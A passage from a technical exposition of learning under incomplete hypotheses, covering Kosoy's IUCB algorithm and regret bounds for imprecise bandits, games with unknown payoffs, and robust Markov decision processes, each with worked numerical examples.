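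For 10,000 rounds this limit is 152. If M₁ is true, the shortfall reaches the limit with a probability of at most 1%. In that case the agent loses at most 0.2 per round on arm 2, so the expected regret is at most 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 20. If M₂ is true, the agent loses at most 153 before it switches, and after that its expected reward is at least 0.6 per round. For a million rounds the limit is 1,858, so the regret per round falls from about 0.015 to 0.002.

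As with the best-average rule, Murphy gains nothing by giving high rewards for a while. Suppose M₂ is true in the game of 10,000 rounds. If arm 1's reward averages 0.4 from the start, the agent switches after about 760 rounds. If it averages 0.7 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.4 afterwards, the agent switches after about 2,260 rounds. In both cases, the agent's shortfall when it switches is 152.

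Both parts of the rule are necessary. An agent that was also pessimistic about which hypothesis is true would see a guarantee of only 0.4 on either arm, so it could stay with an arm that yields 0.4 and never have a reason to switch. An agent that was optimistic within hypotheses would do badly if there were a third arm whose expected reward could be anything from 0 to 1. It would pull that arm in the hope of getting 1, Murphy would give it 0, and no amount of data would refute the hypothesis, because it allows 0.

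### The IUCB algorithm

With two hypotheses, the agent can test them one at a time. With a continuous family, it has to rule out many at once. Kosoy's algorithm for this is IUCB, or imprecise UCB. It describes each hypothesis by a list of numbers θ, such as the two constants in the traffic example, and each outcome by a list of numbers y, such as the traffic on the three roads. It works in cycles:

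1. Keep a confidence set of all θ that the data have not ruled out. At the start, it contains every hypothesis.
2. Find the θ in this set with the highest maximin value, and the best arm a under that θ.
3. Pull arm a repeatedly and keep track of the average outcome ȳ. For each θ in the set, let d(θ) be the distance from θ to the nearest parameters that fit ȳ exactly.
4. After τ pulls, stop if some θ in the set has d(θ) ≥ 2(D + 1)η/√τ. Here D is the dimension of the space that contains the parameters, and η is an allowance for noise.
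5. Remove every θ with d(θ) > η/√τ from the set, and go back to step 2.

The allowance is divided by √τ because the error in an average of τ noisy outcomes shrinks at that rate. Suppose D = 2 and η = 3. After 400 pulls, the agent stops if some hypothesis differs from the average by 0.9 or more, and it keeps only the hypotheses within 0.15. After 10,000 pulls, the two thresholds are 0.18 and 0.03. Because the gap between the thresholds is wide, the agent changes arms only when the data can remove a large part of the set.

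A cycle can therefore last until the end of the game. In that case ȳ fits all remaining hypotheses fairly well, including the optimistic one, so the agent earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees.

Each cycle that ends narrows the set in some direction by a factor of at least 2(D + 1). Kosoy proves that this cuts the volume of the set's convex hull by at least 1/e², or about 13.5%. After enough cuts the set is thin in one direction, and the same argument applies to the remaining dimensions. There are at most about D² cycles, up to a logarithmic factor.

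The stopping rule also limits the regret within a cycle. Until the agent stops, its average reward over the cycle's first τ rounds is below the optimistic value by at most a constant times η(D + 1)/√τ, so the regret over a cycle of τ rounds is at most a constant times η(D + 1)√τ. If K cycles take N rounds in total, the square roots of their lengths add up to at most √(KN). With K of order D², the total regret is of order ηD²√N.

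### Four assumptions

Kosoy's bounds rest on four assumptions about the hypotheses and the reward:

- A credal set restricts only the expected outcome, and Murphy is free to choose the rest of the distribution. This is a mild condition, because the outcome can include extra quantities, such as the square of the reward.
- The restrictions are equations, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema add up to 0.8 on average". They can't be inequalities, such as "the average is at least 0.8".
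- The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and a small change in the outcome changes it only a little. For a finite list of outcomes this holds automatically once the rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
- For each arm, the equations are linear in the expected outcome and also linear in the unknown parameters. The family of hypotheses has a finite dimension, however many arms there are.

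The traffic example satisfies all four. So do ordinary stochastic linear bandits, in which the expected reward is linear in the arm, with unknown coefficients.

### How fast the agent learns

Under these assumptions, the regret of IUCB is at most of order

(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N. D is again the dimension of the hypothesis family, and W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the agent only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

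S measures the angle at which the permitted expected outcomes meet the edge of the set of all possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts the expected outcome to a straight line across it. If the line passes at distance h from the centre, then S = √(1 − h²), which is half the length of the line inside the disc. A line at h = 0.995 has S = 0.1. If the line is actually at h = 0.98, then S = 0.2, so an error of 0.015 in h has doubled Murphy's range. The same error for a line through the centre changes S by about 0.0001. When S is small, the agent therefore has to know θ very precisely to know what Murphy can do.

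R is a kind of condition number that measures how unevenly the arms respond to a change in the parameters. If R is large, two hypotheses can be almost identical for one arm and very different for another, so the agent may learn little from pulling the wrong arm.

Both parameters are small for some natural families of hypotheses. Kosoy shows that S = 1 and R ≤ 4n when an outcome is a sequence of n observations and each hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some of them given the earlier ones. For example, R ≤ 12 for the doctor who treats a patient with three symptoms.

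The constants are still very large. In the simplified version of that example, Murphy controls symptom B, and symptom C has one unknown probability if B occurs and another if it doesn't. Then D = 4, W = 2, S = 1 and R ≤ 8. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2 per round, but with these values Kosoy's explicit bound for finite lists of outcomes drops below 2 per round only after nearly 100 billion rounds. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but a designer can't use the bound to decide how many months of treatment are enough.

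The regret grows much more slowly if wrong hypotheses give themselves away. Suppose another hypothesis has a value at least as high as the true one, but its best arm is not a best arm under the true one. Kosoy calls the distance between the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses permit for that arm the gap, and g is the smallest such distance in the whole family. If g is positive, the regret is at most of order

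(R²/S²) · D⁴ · W^(5/3) · (ln N)/g,

again up to less important factors.

In the two-arm example the gap is zero, because Murphy can set arm 1's expected reward to 0.6 under both hypotheses. Suppose arm 1 has an expected reward between 0.6 and 0.7 under M₁ and between 0.4 and 0.5 under M₂, with the two ranges reversed for arm 2. The agent can then pull arm 1 for 200 · ln N rounds and check whether the average reward is above 0.55. The probability of a wrong conclusion is at most 1/N. For a million rounds, the test takes 2,763 pulls and adds at most 553 to the shortfall. For a billion rounds, it takes 4,145 pulls and adds at most 829, compared with a shortfall limit of about 72,000 under the earlier rule.

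### Hypotheses that no algorithm can learn quickly

Lower bounds show which parts of these formulas are unavoidable. A result by Dani, Hayes and Kakade for ordinary linear bandits implies that regret must grow at least in proportion to D√N. Kosoy adds two constructions showing that R and S also matter.

In the construction for R, each hypothesis has one good arm. For every arm that isn't very close to the good one, the permitted outcomes are almost the same under all hypotheses, so pulling it reveals almost nothing about which arm is good. If R grows as N^(3/2), the regret is proportional to N, so the agent fails to learn. In any bound of the form g(R)·√N, g(R) must therefore grow at least as fast as the cube root of R.

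The construction for S shows why the assumptions exclude inequalities. In its limiting case, the outcome is a point y in a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 (D now stands for the dimension of the ball). The agent chooses a direction x as its arm and receives the reward x·y. Each hypothesis has a direction u and requires the expected outcome to satisfy u·y ≤ ½. The permitted expected outcomes are therefore the part of the ball on one side of a plane.

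If the agent knew u, it could play −u and guarantee −½. Any direction x more than 60 degrees from −u guarantees only −1, because Murphy can answer with −x. When he does, the agent learns only that the true hypothesis permits −x. If the hypothesis were the equation u·y = ½, D independent average outcomes would determine u. With an inequality, the agent has to rule out directions gradually, and the number of directions grows very quickly with the dimension.

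Kosoy proves that the regret in this limit is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 1/3 for D = 4, 0.9 for D = 21 and 0.98 for D = 101. In 21 dimensions, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 46,000 in a million rounds under some hypothesis. The exponent approaches 1 as D grows, so no rate N^p with a fixed p below 1 can hold for half-spaces in all dimensions.

The same problem affects agents that observe only their reward. The reward is a single number, so a linear equation on its expected value either fixes that value or doesn't restrict it. The interesting hypotheses in between, such as "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.6", are inequalities. They caused no problem with two arms, but Kosoy found in early attempts that simple families of such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds, for reasons similar to those behind the half-space result.

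An agent can sometimes get around this by recording powers of the reward. For example, a hypothesis might set the expected square of the reward to 0.25, which lets Murphy choose any average from −0.5 to 0.5. This constraint is an equation, so IUCB can handle it. It is usually easier to observe something in addition to the reward, as in the traffic example.

### Games with unknown payoffs

O'Donoghue and colleagues studied a special case before Kosoy's thesis. Two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The learner doesn't know the payoffs, but after each round it sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff. The opponent can't see which action the learner draws from its mixed strategy, so the benchmark is the game's value in mixed strategies. Each mixed strategy counts as one arm.

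O'Donoghue and colleagues adapt UCB to this problem. The learner adds a bonus to its estimate of every entry in the payoff table, then plays the maximin strategy of the resulting game. It is again optimistic about the unknown payoffs and pessimistic about the opponent. With k actions for the learner and m for the opponent, the regret is at most of order √(kmN), up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 has a better bound that doesn't depend on m, but it did worse in their experiments because it doesn't use the table.

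They also show what happens without consistent optimism. Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method, draws one hypothesis at random from the learner's current beliefs in each round and plays the best strategy for that hypothesis. In the following example of payoffs to the learner, the learner initially believes that r is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and its true value is 1.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B |
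|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays first row | r | 0 |
| Opponent plays second row | 0 | −1 |

The value of the game is 0. The opponent always plays the second row, so the learner never finds out what r is. In half of the rounds, Thompson sampling draws r = −1, and the best strategy under that hypothesis is to toss a fair coin between A and B. The learner therefore plays B in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. It loses about 250 in 1,000 rounds, and the loss grows at the same rate forever. An optimistic learner assumes r = 1 and always plays A, so it has no regret even though it never learns r either.

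In another experiment, the learner had ten actions and nature had five. Payoffs were random, and each run lasted 1,000 rounds. In one version, nature followed a random strategy that changed every 50 rounds. In the other, it always played the reply that was worst for the learner, given the learner's strategy. K-learning is a Bayesian method with built-in optimism, and ordinary UCB treats the problem as a stochastic bandit.

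| | Mean reward, changing nature | Negative rewards | Mean reward, worst reply | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB for games | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

When nature was indifferent, ordinary UCB earned about 0.27 more per round than UCB for games, but when nature was hostile, it earned about 2.0 less. These figures come from one kind of random game, so the size of the trade-off could be quite different in other games.

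O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm can guarantee regret of order log N against every opponent, even if the constant may depend on the payoffs. But Kosoy's result for families with a gap gives logarithmic regret in such games, though the bound contains the factor (km)^(17/3), which exceeds 10¹¹ when each side has ten actions.

Later work shows that rates close to log N are possible without a gap between hypotheses. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that UCB for games can't guarantee regret below order √N, even in easy games where each player has two actions. The opponent in the proof plays close to its equilibrium strategy for about half of the rounds, then exploits the remaining errors in the learner's estimates. The paper also gives an algorithm for these small games whose regret grows only as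 a power of log N. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends this to all finite games in which the learner sees the opponent's actions.

*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the pure maximin value as its benchmark, as Kosoy does. It proves that an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits has regret of order log N, with a constant that depends on the game, even if the learner sees only its own reward. So reward alone can be enough when there are few actions. The paper also proves logarithmic bounds for large sets of actions if the payoff is linear in each player's action.

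### Better bounds and faster algorithms

For ordinary linear bandits, Kosoy's bound grows with the square of the dimension, although algorithms with linear growth already existed. Appel and Kosoy closed this gap in 2025 for imprecise linear bandits, which they call robust linear bandits. Their regret is at most of order

D · (1/S + 1) · R · √(WN),

up to logarithms. For a family of dimension 20, the factor D² = 400 becomes 20. The proof uses a different algorithm, based on the decision-estimation method, which in each round weighs the expected regret of an action against the information it provides.

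That algorithm works from predictions of the outcomes, and a prediction can agree with an incomplete hypothesis while still overestimating the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm really pays 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, yet it is too high in every round. With complete hypotheses, a prediction close to the true hypothesis is also close to the true reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore have to limit overestimates of the reward separately.

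Neither IUCB nor the 2025 algorithm comes with a guarantee that a computer can run it in reasonable time. Finding the most optimistic hypothesis means searching over all hypotheses and all arms, with a minimisation over Murphy's choices inside the search. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √N, up to logarithms. It applies when the arms and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball, the reward is linear, and the hypotheses are systems of linear equations. Their algorithm gives each arm the score

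U(a) = min_y [r(a, y) + λ · p(a, y)],

where p(a, y) is a penalty that is large if the combination of arm and outcome is unlike anything the agent has seen. For a familiar arm, Murphy can choose a bad outcome that has occurred before at almost no penalty, so the score is close to the worst case. For an unfamiliar arm every outcome carries a large penalty, so the score is high and the agent wants to try it.

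The agent pulls the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome ȳ after each pull. It stops when n · p(a, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of pulls in the current block, then updates the penalty and chooses again. There are only about log N such updates. Each block adds at most about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ more, so the total is roughly λ · log N + N/λ. With λ = √N, both terms are of order √N, ignoring the logarithm. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order N^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √N when they gave it their notes.

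Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all distributions over a finite list of outcomes) or the ball of arms with a polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a family of problems in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. With a short list of arms, a designer can avoid this hardness by running Exp3, whose regret in hindsight also bounds the maximin regret. With a continuous range of arms and a finite list of outcomes, as in the doctor's choice of doses, the regret bounds still hold, but no algorithm can solve all such problems efficiently unless P = NP.

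## Learning in environments with states

In a bandit problem, every round starts in the same situation, but in most tasks an agent's action also affects the situation it faces next. For example, a robot that drains its battery today has fewer options tomorrow. Learning theory models such tasks as Markov decision processes. When a hypothesis leaves open how one situation leads to another, Murphy chooses among the possibilities it allows.

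### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state s′ follows a distribution P(s, a) that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The agent maximises the expected discounted sum r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …. This sum omits the factor 1 − γ used earlier.

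In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a credal set 𝒫(s, a) instead of a single distribution, and Murphy picks a distribution from that set. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.5, and the process always continues. "Fast" gives a reward of 1, and the process continues with a probability p that Murphy picks between 0.5 and 0.9. If the process ends, the agent gets no further reward.

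If the agent always plays safe, its value v satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.9v, so v = 5. If it always plays fast, v = 1 + 0.9p·v, so v = 1/(1 − 0.9p).

| Policy | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 |
| Always fast | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| Fast once, then always safe | 3.25 | 5.05 |

The maximin policy is to play safe. Always playing fast would have the higher guarantee only if Murphy's lowest permitted probability were above 0.889.

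### The worst-case Bellman equation

With many states, there are too many policies to list. The agent can instead solve one equation per state:

v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)].

This is the worst-case version of the Bellman equation for ordinary decision processes. In the example it becomes v = max(0.5 + 0.9v, 1 + 0.45v), whose solution is v = 5.

To solve the equation, the agent can start with v = 0 in every state and repeatedly replace v with the right-hand side, a method called value iteration. In the example this gives 1, 1.45 and 1.805, the values of games that last one, two and three rounds. The agent starts with fast in the first two games, because it has little future reward to lose, and with safe in longer ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ.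 In the example, 59 repetitions bring v within 0.01 of the true value.

The Bellman equation gives the maximin value only if Murphy's choices at different states and actions are independent. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, proved the equation under this condition in 2005. The condition is a form of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider require of sets of priors. Suppose a courier has to cross two bridges. One is open with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The courier gets across both with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.16. But the Bellman equation lets Murphy use p = 0.2 at one bridge and p = 0.8 at the other, so it gives only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is a valid guarantee, but a needlessly pessimistic one. A quick way to spot dependent choices is to look for an unknown constant that affects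 the transitions out of two different states. Hypotheses that contain one usually lead to much harder optimisation problems.

A weaker condition lets Murphy choose separately for each state, but not for each action. One of Grand-Clément's examples is matching pennies with states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad one gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If Murphy picks p between 0 and 1 without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin and guarantee an expected discounted reward of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. If he can pick separate probabilities for each action, he always sends the agent to the bad state, and the value is 0.

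Convexity matters here too. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can toss a coin once, see which state it reaches, and go to the good state on every later visit. This guarantees 4.29, more than any policy that ignores history can guarantee. The advantage disappears if Murphy is also allowed to fix p = 1/2, because the agent then has nothing to learn.

### The same problem as a two-player game

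We can write any robust decision process with independent choices as a zero-sum stochastic game, in which two players take turns and the state changes between moves:

1. In state s, the agent picks an action a.
2. The game moves to a new state that records s and a. There Murphy picks one of the corners of 𝒫(s, a).
3. Chance draws the next state from that corner, and the agent moves again.

In the example, Murphy moves only after the agent plays fast. He chooses a continuation probability of 0.5 or 0.9, or randomises to get any value in between. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that the translation works in both directions for credal sets with finitely many corners. It preserves the whole distribution of the total reward, up to a constant factor, so it works for agents that care about risk as well as the average.

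Their result also implies that solving robust decision processes is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The difficulty arises for very patient agents. In the safe and fast example with γ = 0.999, value iteration needs about 10,800 repetitions to come within 0.01 of the true value.

### Learning from a simulator or from the world

So far the agent has known the credal sets. When it has to learn them, there are two quite different problems.

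Most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes a simulator. The agent trains in an ordinary decision process, called the nominal model, and the designer puts a ball of a chosen radius around each of the model's distributions. Murphy picks a distribution from each ball when the agent is deployed. For instance, the agent might estimate by trial that fast continues with probability 0.7 in the simulator. If the designer chose a radius of 0.2, Murphy could then pick any probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

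*ORVIT* (2025) defines regret for this setting as the maximin value minus the worst-case value of the policy that the agent used in each episode. An agent that plays fast throughout an episode therefore has a regret of 5 − 1.82 = 3.18, whatever rewards it receives in the simulator.

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent learns from the uncertain environment itself. Murphy acts during learning, and the agent doesn't know the credal sets. Regret is the maximin value minus the reward the agent collects. If Murphy picks 0.9 in every round, always playing fast has a regret of 5 − 5.26 = −0.26. The agent could get a good estimate of a simulator's fixed probability from 1,000 trials, but it can't infer from 1,000 rounds at 0.9 that Murphy will pick 0.9 in the next.

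Recent work on the simulator problem mostly studies how an agent can explore efficiently when it can't restart the simulator in an arbitrary state. The main obstacle is a state that matters in the worst case but seldom occurs in training. Suppose a deployed robot might fall in 1 episode out of 10, but the simulated robot falls in only 1 out of a million. The agent then needs about a million episodes to see a fall. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures this mismatch with a "supremal visitation ratio". It constructs examples in which no agent can learn efficiently when the ratio is large, and gives an efficient algorithm with the best possible dependence on the ratio and the number of episodes.

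Other papers handle large numbers of states by describing them with features. In the linear case, the algorithm in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) has regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes and in proportion to the number of features. This holds for balls defined by two common measures of distance between distributions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses linear features for several agents that learn together, and defines regret by the most that any one agent could have gained from switching to a better policy.

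None of this helps when no good simulator exists. A household robot can practise lifting cups in simulation, but a simulator that predicted its owners' behaviour would have to model people.

### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

In bandits with few arms, an agent can keep its regret low even against the best arm in hindsight. In an environment with states, each policy is in effect an arm, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

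Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that this makes the hindsight benchmark unworkable. In their games, the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. The proof uses a kind of combination lock with H steps. A secret code of H bits stays the same in every episode, and the learner gets the high reward only if it follows the code at every step. At each step it is in one of two states. A random string, redrawn each episode, determines which state is the right one, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether it has made a mistake and can only find out from the final reward.

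The learner therefore has to search among 2^H codes. Over T episodes, its regret against the best policy in hindsight is at least of order

min(√(2^H · T), T).

The regret grows in proportion to T until T reaches about a million for H = 20, or about a trillion for H = 40.

The maximin value avoids this problem because Murphy could draw a new code for each episode. Every policy would then open the lock with probability 2^(−H), so a learner that never finds the code has almost no maximin regret.

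*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) has an even simpler example. An opponent announces a random bit at each of H steps, and the learner earns 1 if it guesses the last bit correctly. Any learner earns 0.5 per episode on average. But with H = 22 and a million episodes, the first 21 bits in most episodes form a sequence that no other episode shares. A policy chosen in hindsight can use that sequence to identify the episode and guess the right final bit. Every learner's regret against that policy is at least 250,000.

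A drawback of the maximin benchmark is that an agent with low maximin regret may never open the lock, even if the secret code is fixed. A designer who knows that the code is fixed can add this as a hypothesis, which has a much higher maximin value, but the agent still needs about 2^H episodes to learn it.

### Measuring how far an estimate is from a hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps a running estimate of what will happen after each action. In each round it compares this estimate with its hypotheses, picks an action, and updates the estimate. With complete hypotheses, an ordinary distance between distributions is enough for the comparison. With incomplete ones the distance has to be one-sided, because a precise estimate can agree perfectly with a vague hypothesis. For two credal sets Ψ and Φ, they define

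D(Ψ → Φ) = max_{μ ∈ Ψ} min_{ν ∈ Φ} D(μ, ν).

This is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ. The underlying distance D is the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 − Σ_o √(μ(o)·ν(o)).

Suppose the estimated probability that fast continues is 0.6, and a hypothesis allows any value from 0.5 to 0.9. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero because 0.6 is within that range. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is measured from the furthest permitted value, 0.9, and its square is 1 − (√0.54 + √0.04) = 0.065. Only the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis counts. If the estimate were 0.3, the nearest permitted value would be 0.5, at a squared distance of 0.021.

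### The estimator as a prediction market

The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the current estimate serves as the market's odds. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

After action a and observation o, the bettor for hypothesis M finds the distribution μ in M(a) that is closest to the market's distribution m. Its wealth is then multiplied by

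√(μ(o)/m(o)) + D²(m → M(a)).

Suppose the market puts the probability of continuing at 0.4 and the hypothesis allows 0.5 to 0.9, so μ gives 0.5. The bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.123 if the process continues and shrinks by a factor of 0.918 if it ends. The expected factor is exactly 1 if the market is right, 1.02 if the true probability is 0.5, and 1.10 if the true probability is 0.9. So whenever a hypothesis is true and the odds conflict with it, its bettor expects to profit.

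But no bettor can end up with more than the total wealth, so the odds can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long. With a finite number |ℋ| of hypotheses, the squared distances from the estimates to a true hypothesis add up to at most

β = ln(2|ℋ|/δ)

over the whole game, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is 12.2, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a billion.

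An estimate that fits every true hypothesis can still overestimate the reward, so the market also includes a pessimist, who gains whenever the reward is lower than the odds implied. By the same argument, the total overestimate over T rounds is at most √T · (1.67 + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this bound is 470, or 0.047 per round.

### Choosing the action

Next, the agent has to weigh reward against information. Let f̂(a) be the expected reward of action a under the current estimate M̂. The agent chooses the distribution p over actions that minimises

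max_w Σ_M w(M) · E_{a∼p}[V(M) − f̂(a)]

subject to Σ_M w(M) · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

The weights w(M) are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The minimum is called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how much regret the agent must risk on hypotheses that its actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate. It is "fuzzy" because of the weights. A hypothesis with twice the permitted squared distance can still have weight 1/2, so it contributes half of its regret instead of dropping out.

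For example, suppose a safe lever always pays 0.5 and the estimate is that a second lever pays 1 with probability 0.2. The hypothesis Plain puts no constraint on the second lever, so the value of Plain is 0.5. Under the hypothesis Good, the second lever pays 1 with probability at least 0.9, so the value of Good is 0.9. The squared distance from the estimate to Good on that lever is 0.293. If q is the probability of pulling the second lever and w is the weight on Good, with the rest on Plain, then the regret is 0.4w + 0.3q and the constraint is 0.293·w·q ≤ ε².

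If the agent never pulls the second lever, w can be 1 and the regret is 0.4, because the agent would never see evidence against Good. With ε² = 0.001, the best choice is q = 0.067, which cuts the regret to 0.04. The agent then pulls the second lever about once in every 15 pulls to check whether the estimate is right.

Appel and Kosoy set ε² = β/T. With two hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is 6.0, so 0.001 is the right figure for a game of about 6,000 rounds. They prove that the total regret is at most

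2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ,

where dec_ε is the largest coefficient that any estimate can produce and α is the bound on the total overestimate. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε, and the estimator's total errors grow more slowly than T, the regret grows at most as T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

### The bound for robust decision processes

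Appel and Kosoy apply this to environments with states by treating each episode of H steps as one round and the agent's policy for the episode as its action. Every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can't trap the agent for good.

The class of all robust decision processes with S states and A actions is too large for the market. Each hypothesis is therefore replaced with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis recommends one action and requires that, after that action, the expected value of the reward plus a number assigned to the next state is at least some constant. It places no constraints on what Murphy does after any other action. In the safe and fast example, the inequality would be that after "safe", the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state averages at least 5. An agent that knows this can guarantee 5 without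 learning anything about "fast".

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the coefficient for these hypotheses is at most √(HSA) · ε, and the estimator's β is about HS². With ε² = β/T, the regret is therefore of order

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H · √(S³AT).

The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, is H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). Taken at face value, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is only 50 episodes for S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10.

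However, this figure is misleading because Appel and Kosoy assume that Murphy can always hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to 1 or less, while Tian and colleagues allow up to 1 per step, which accounts for one factor of H. On the same scale, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes in this example. At that point, both bounds on regret are 0.1 per episode. After a billion episodes, the new bound is 0.022 and the old one 0.037. With 20 states, the crossover is at 6.4 billion episodes. With 10 states and fewer than 500,000 episodes, the new bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1 per episode.

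The two bounds also use different benchmarks. In Tian and colleagues' games, both players move at the same time, so the benchmark is the game's value in mixed strategies. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, Murphy sees each action before he chooses, so the benchmark can be lower. In matching pennies, the first benchmark is 0.5 and the second is 0. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that a bound against the lower benchmark doesn't carry over to the higher one.

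### Is there an efficient algorithm?

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for a family of bandits, but these bandits have no states.

Tian and colleagues' algorithm is efficient. For each state, it keeps one value estimate and runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm, whose payoff is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It works without observing the opponent's actions. It gives recent rounds more weight because old estimates can be badly out of date.

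*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, shows how much harm old estimates can do. Suppose a late state gives a loss of 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of these losses never rises above 0.01. The part of the learner that decides earlier in the episode therefore receives estimates totalling at most 100, when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. For an algorithm of this type with a fixed rate of forgetting, the best compromise gives regret of order T^(2/3).

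The February paper, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, adapts the rate of forgetting to the opponent. It also uses a more demanding benchmark, which restricts the opponent to the policies he actually used. If Murphy always picked 0.9 in the safe and fast example, this benchmark would be 5.26 instead of 5, so the agent would have to discover that fast is better. The regret is of order √(LT) if the opponent changes policy L times, and at most T^(2/3) in the worst case.

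The November paper achieves regret of order √T against every opponent. Its algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables of future losses, each with its own policy, and mixes these policies differently in each state so that the predictions at successive steps are consistent. But the list can contain up to (HT + 1)^S tables, which is about 10⁸⁰ for S = 20 states, H = 10 steps per episode and T = 1,000 episodes.

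| | Murphy sees the action first? | Regret | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | No | H² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Yes | H · √(S³AT) | No |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | No | Between √T and T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | No | H^(3/2) · S · √(AT) | No |

S is the number of states at a single step, except in the last row, where it is the total across all steps. The first row holds when T is at least H³SA, which is 50,000 episodes in the example above. The November paper lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret as an open problem. Such algorithms exist for learners that can see the opponent's actions, but an agent normally can't observe Murphy's choice of distribution.

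### When the agent can't see the state

Often the agent sees only part of the state. In repeated counterfactual mugging, for example, it can't see Murphy's guess. A robust partially observable Markov decision process adds an observation for each state, and the agent acts on the history of its observations. The value then depends on details of the game that a designer could otherwise overlook.

Suppose an assistant hides a ball under the left cup with probability p, and otherwise under the right cup. On Monday, the agent only sees where the ball was. On Tuesday, it has to guess before it can look, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. Murphy picks p, and the agent has no source of randomness that is hidden from Murphy.

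- If Murphy has to use the same p on both days, the agent can guess the cup it saw on Monday. It is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5.
- If he can pick again on Tuesday and remembers Monday's result, he knows what the agent will guess and uses the other cup. The value is 0.
- If a fair coin decided Monday's cup and Murphy never saw the result, it works as a hidden coin for the agent, and the value is 0.5 again.
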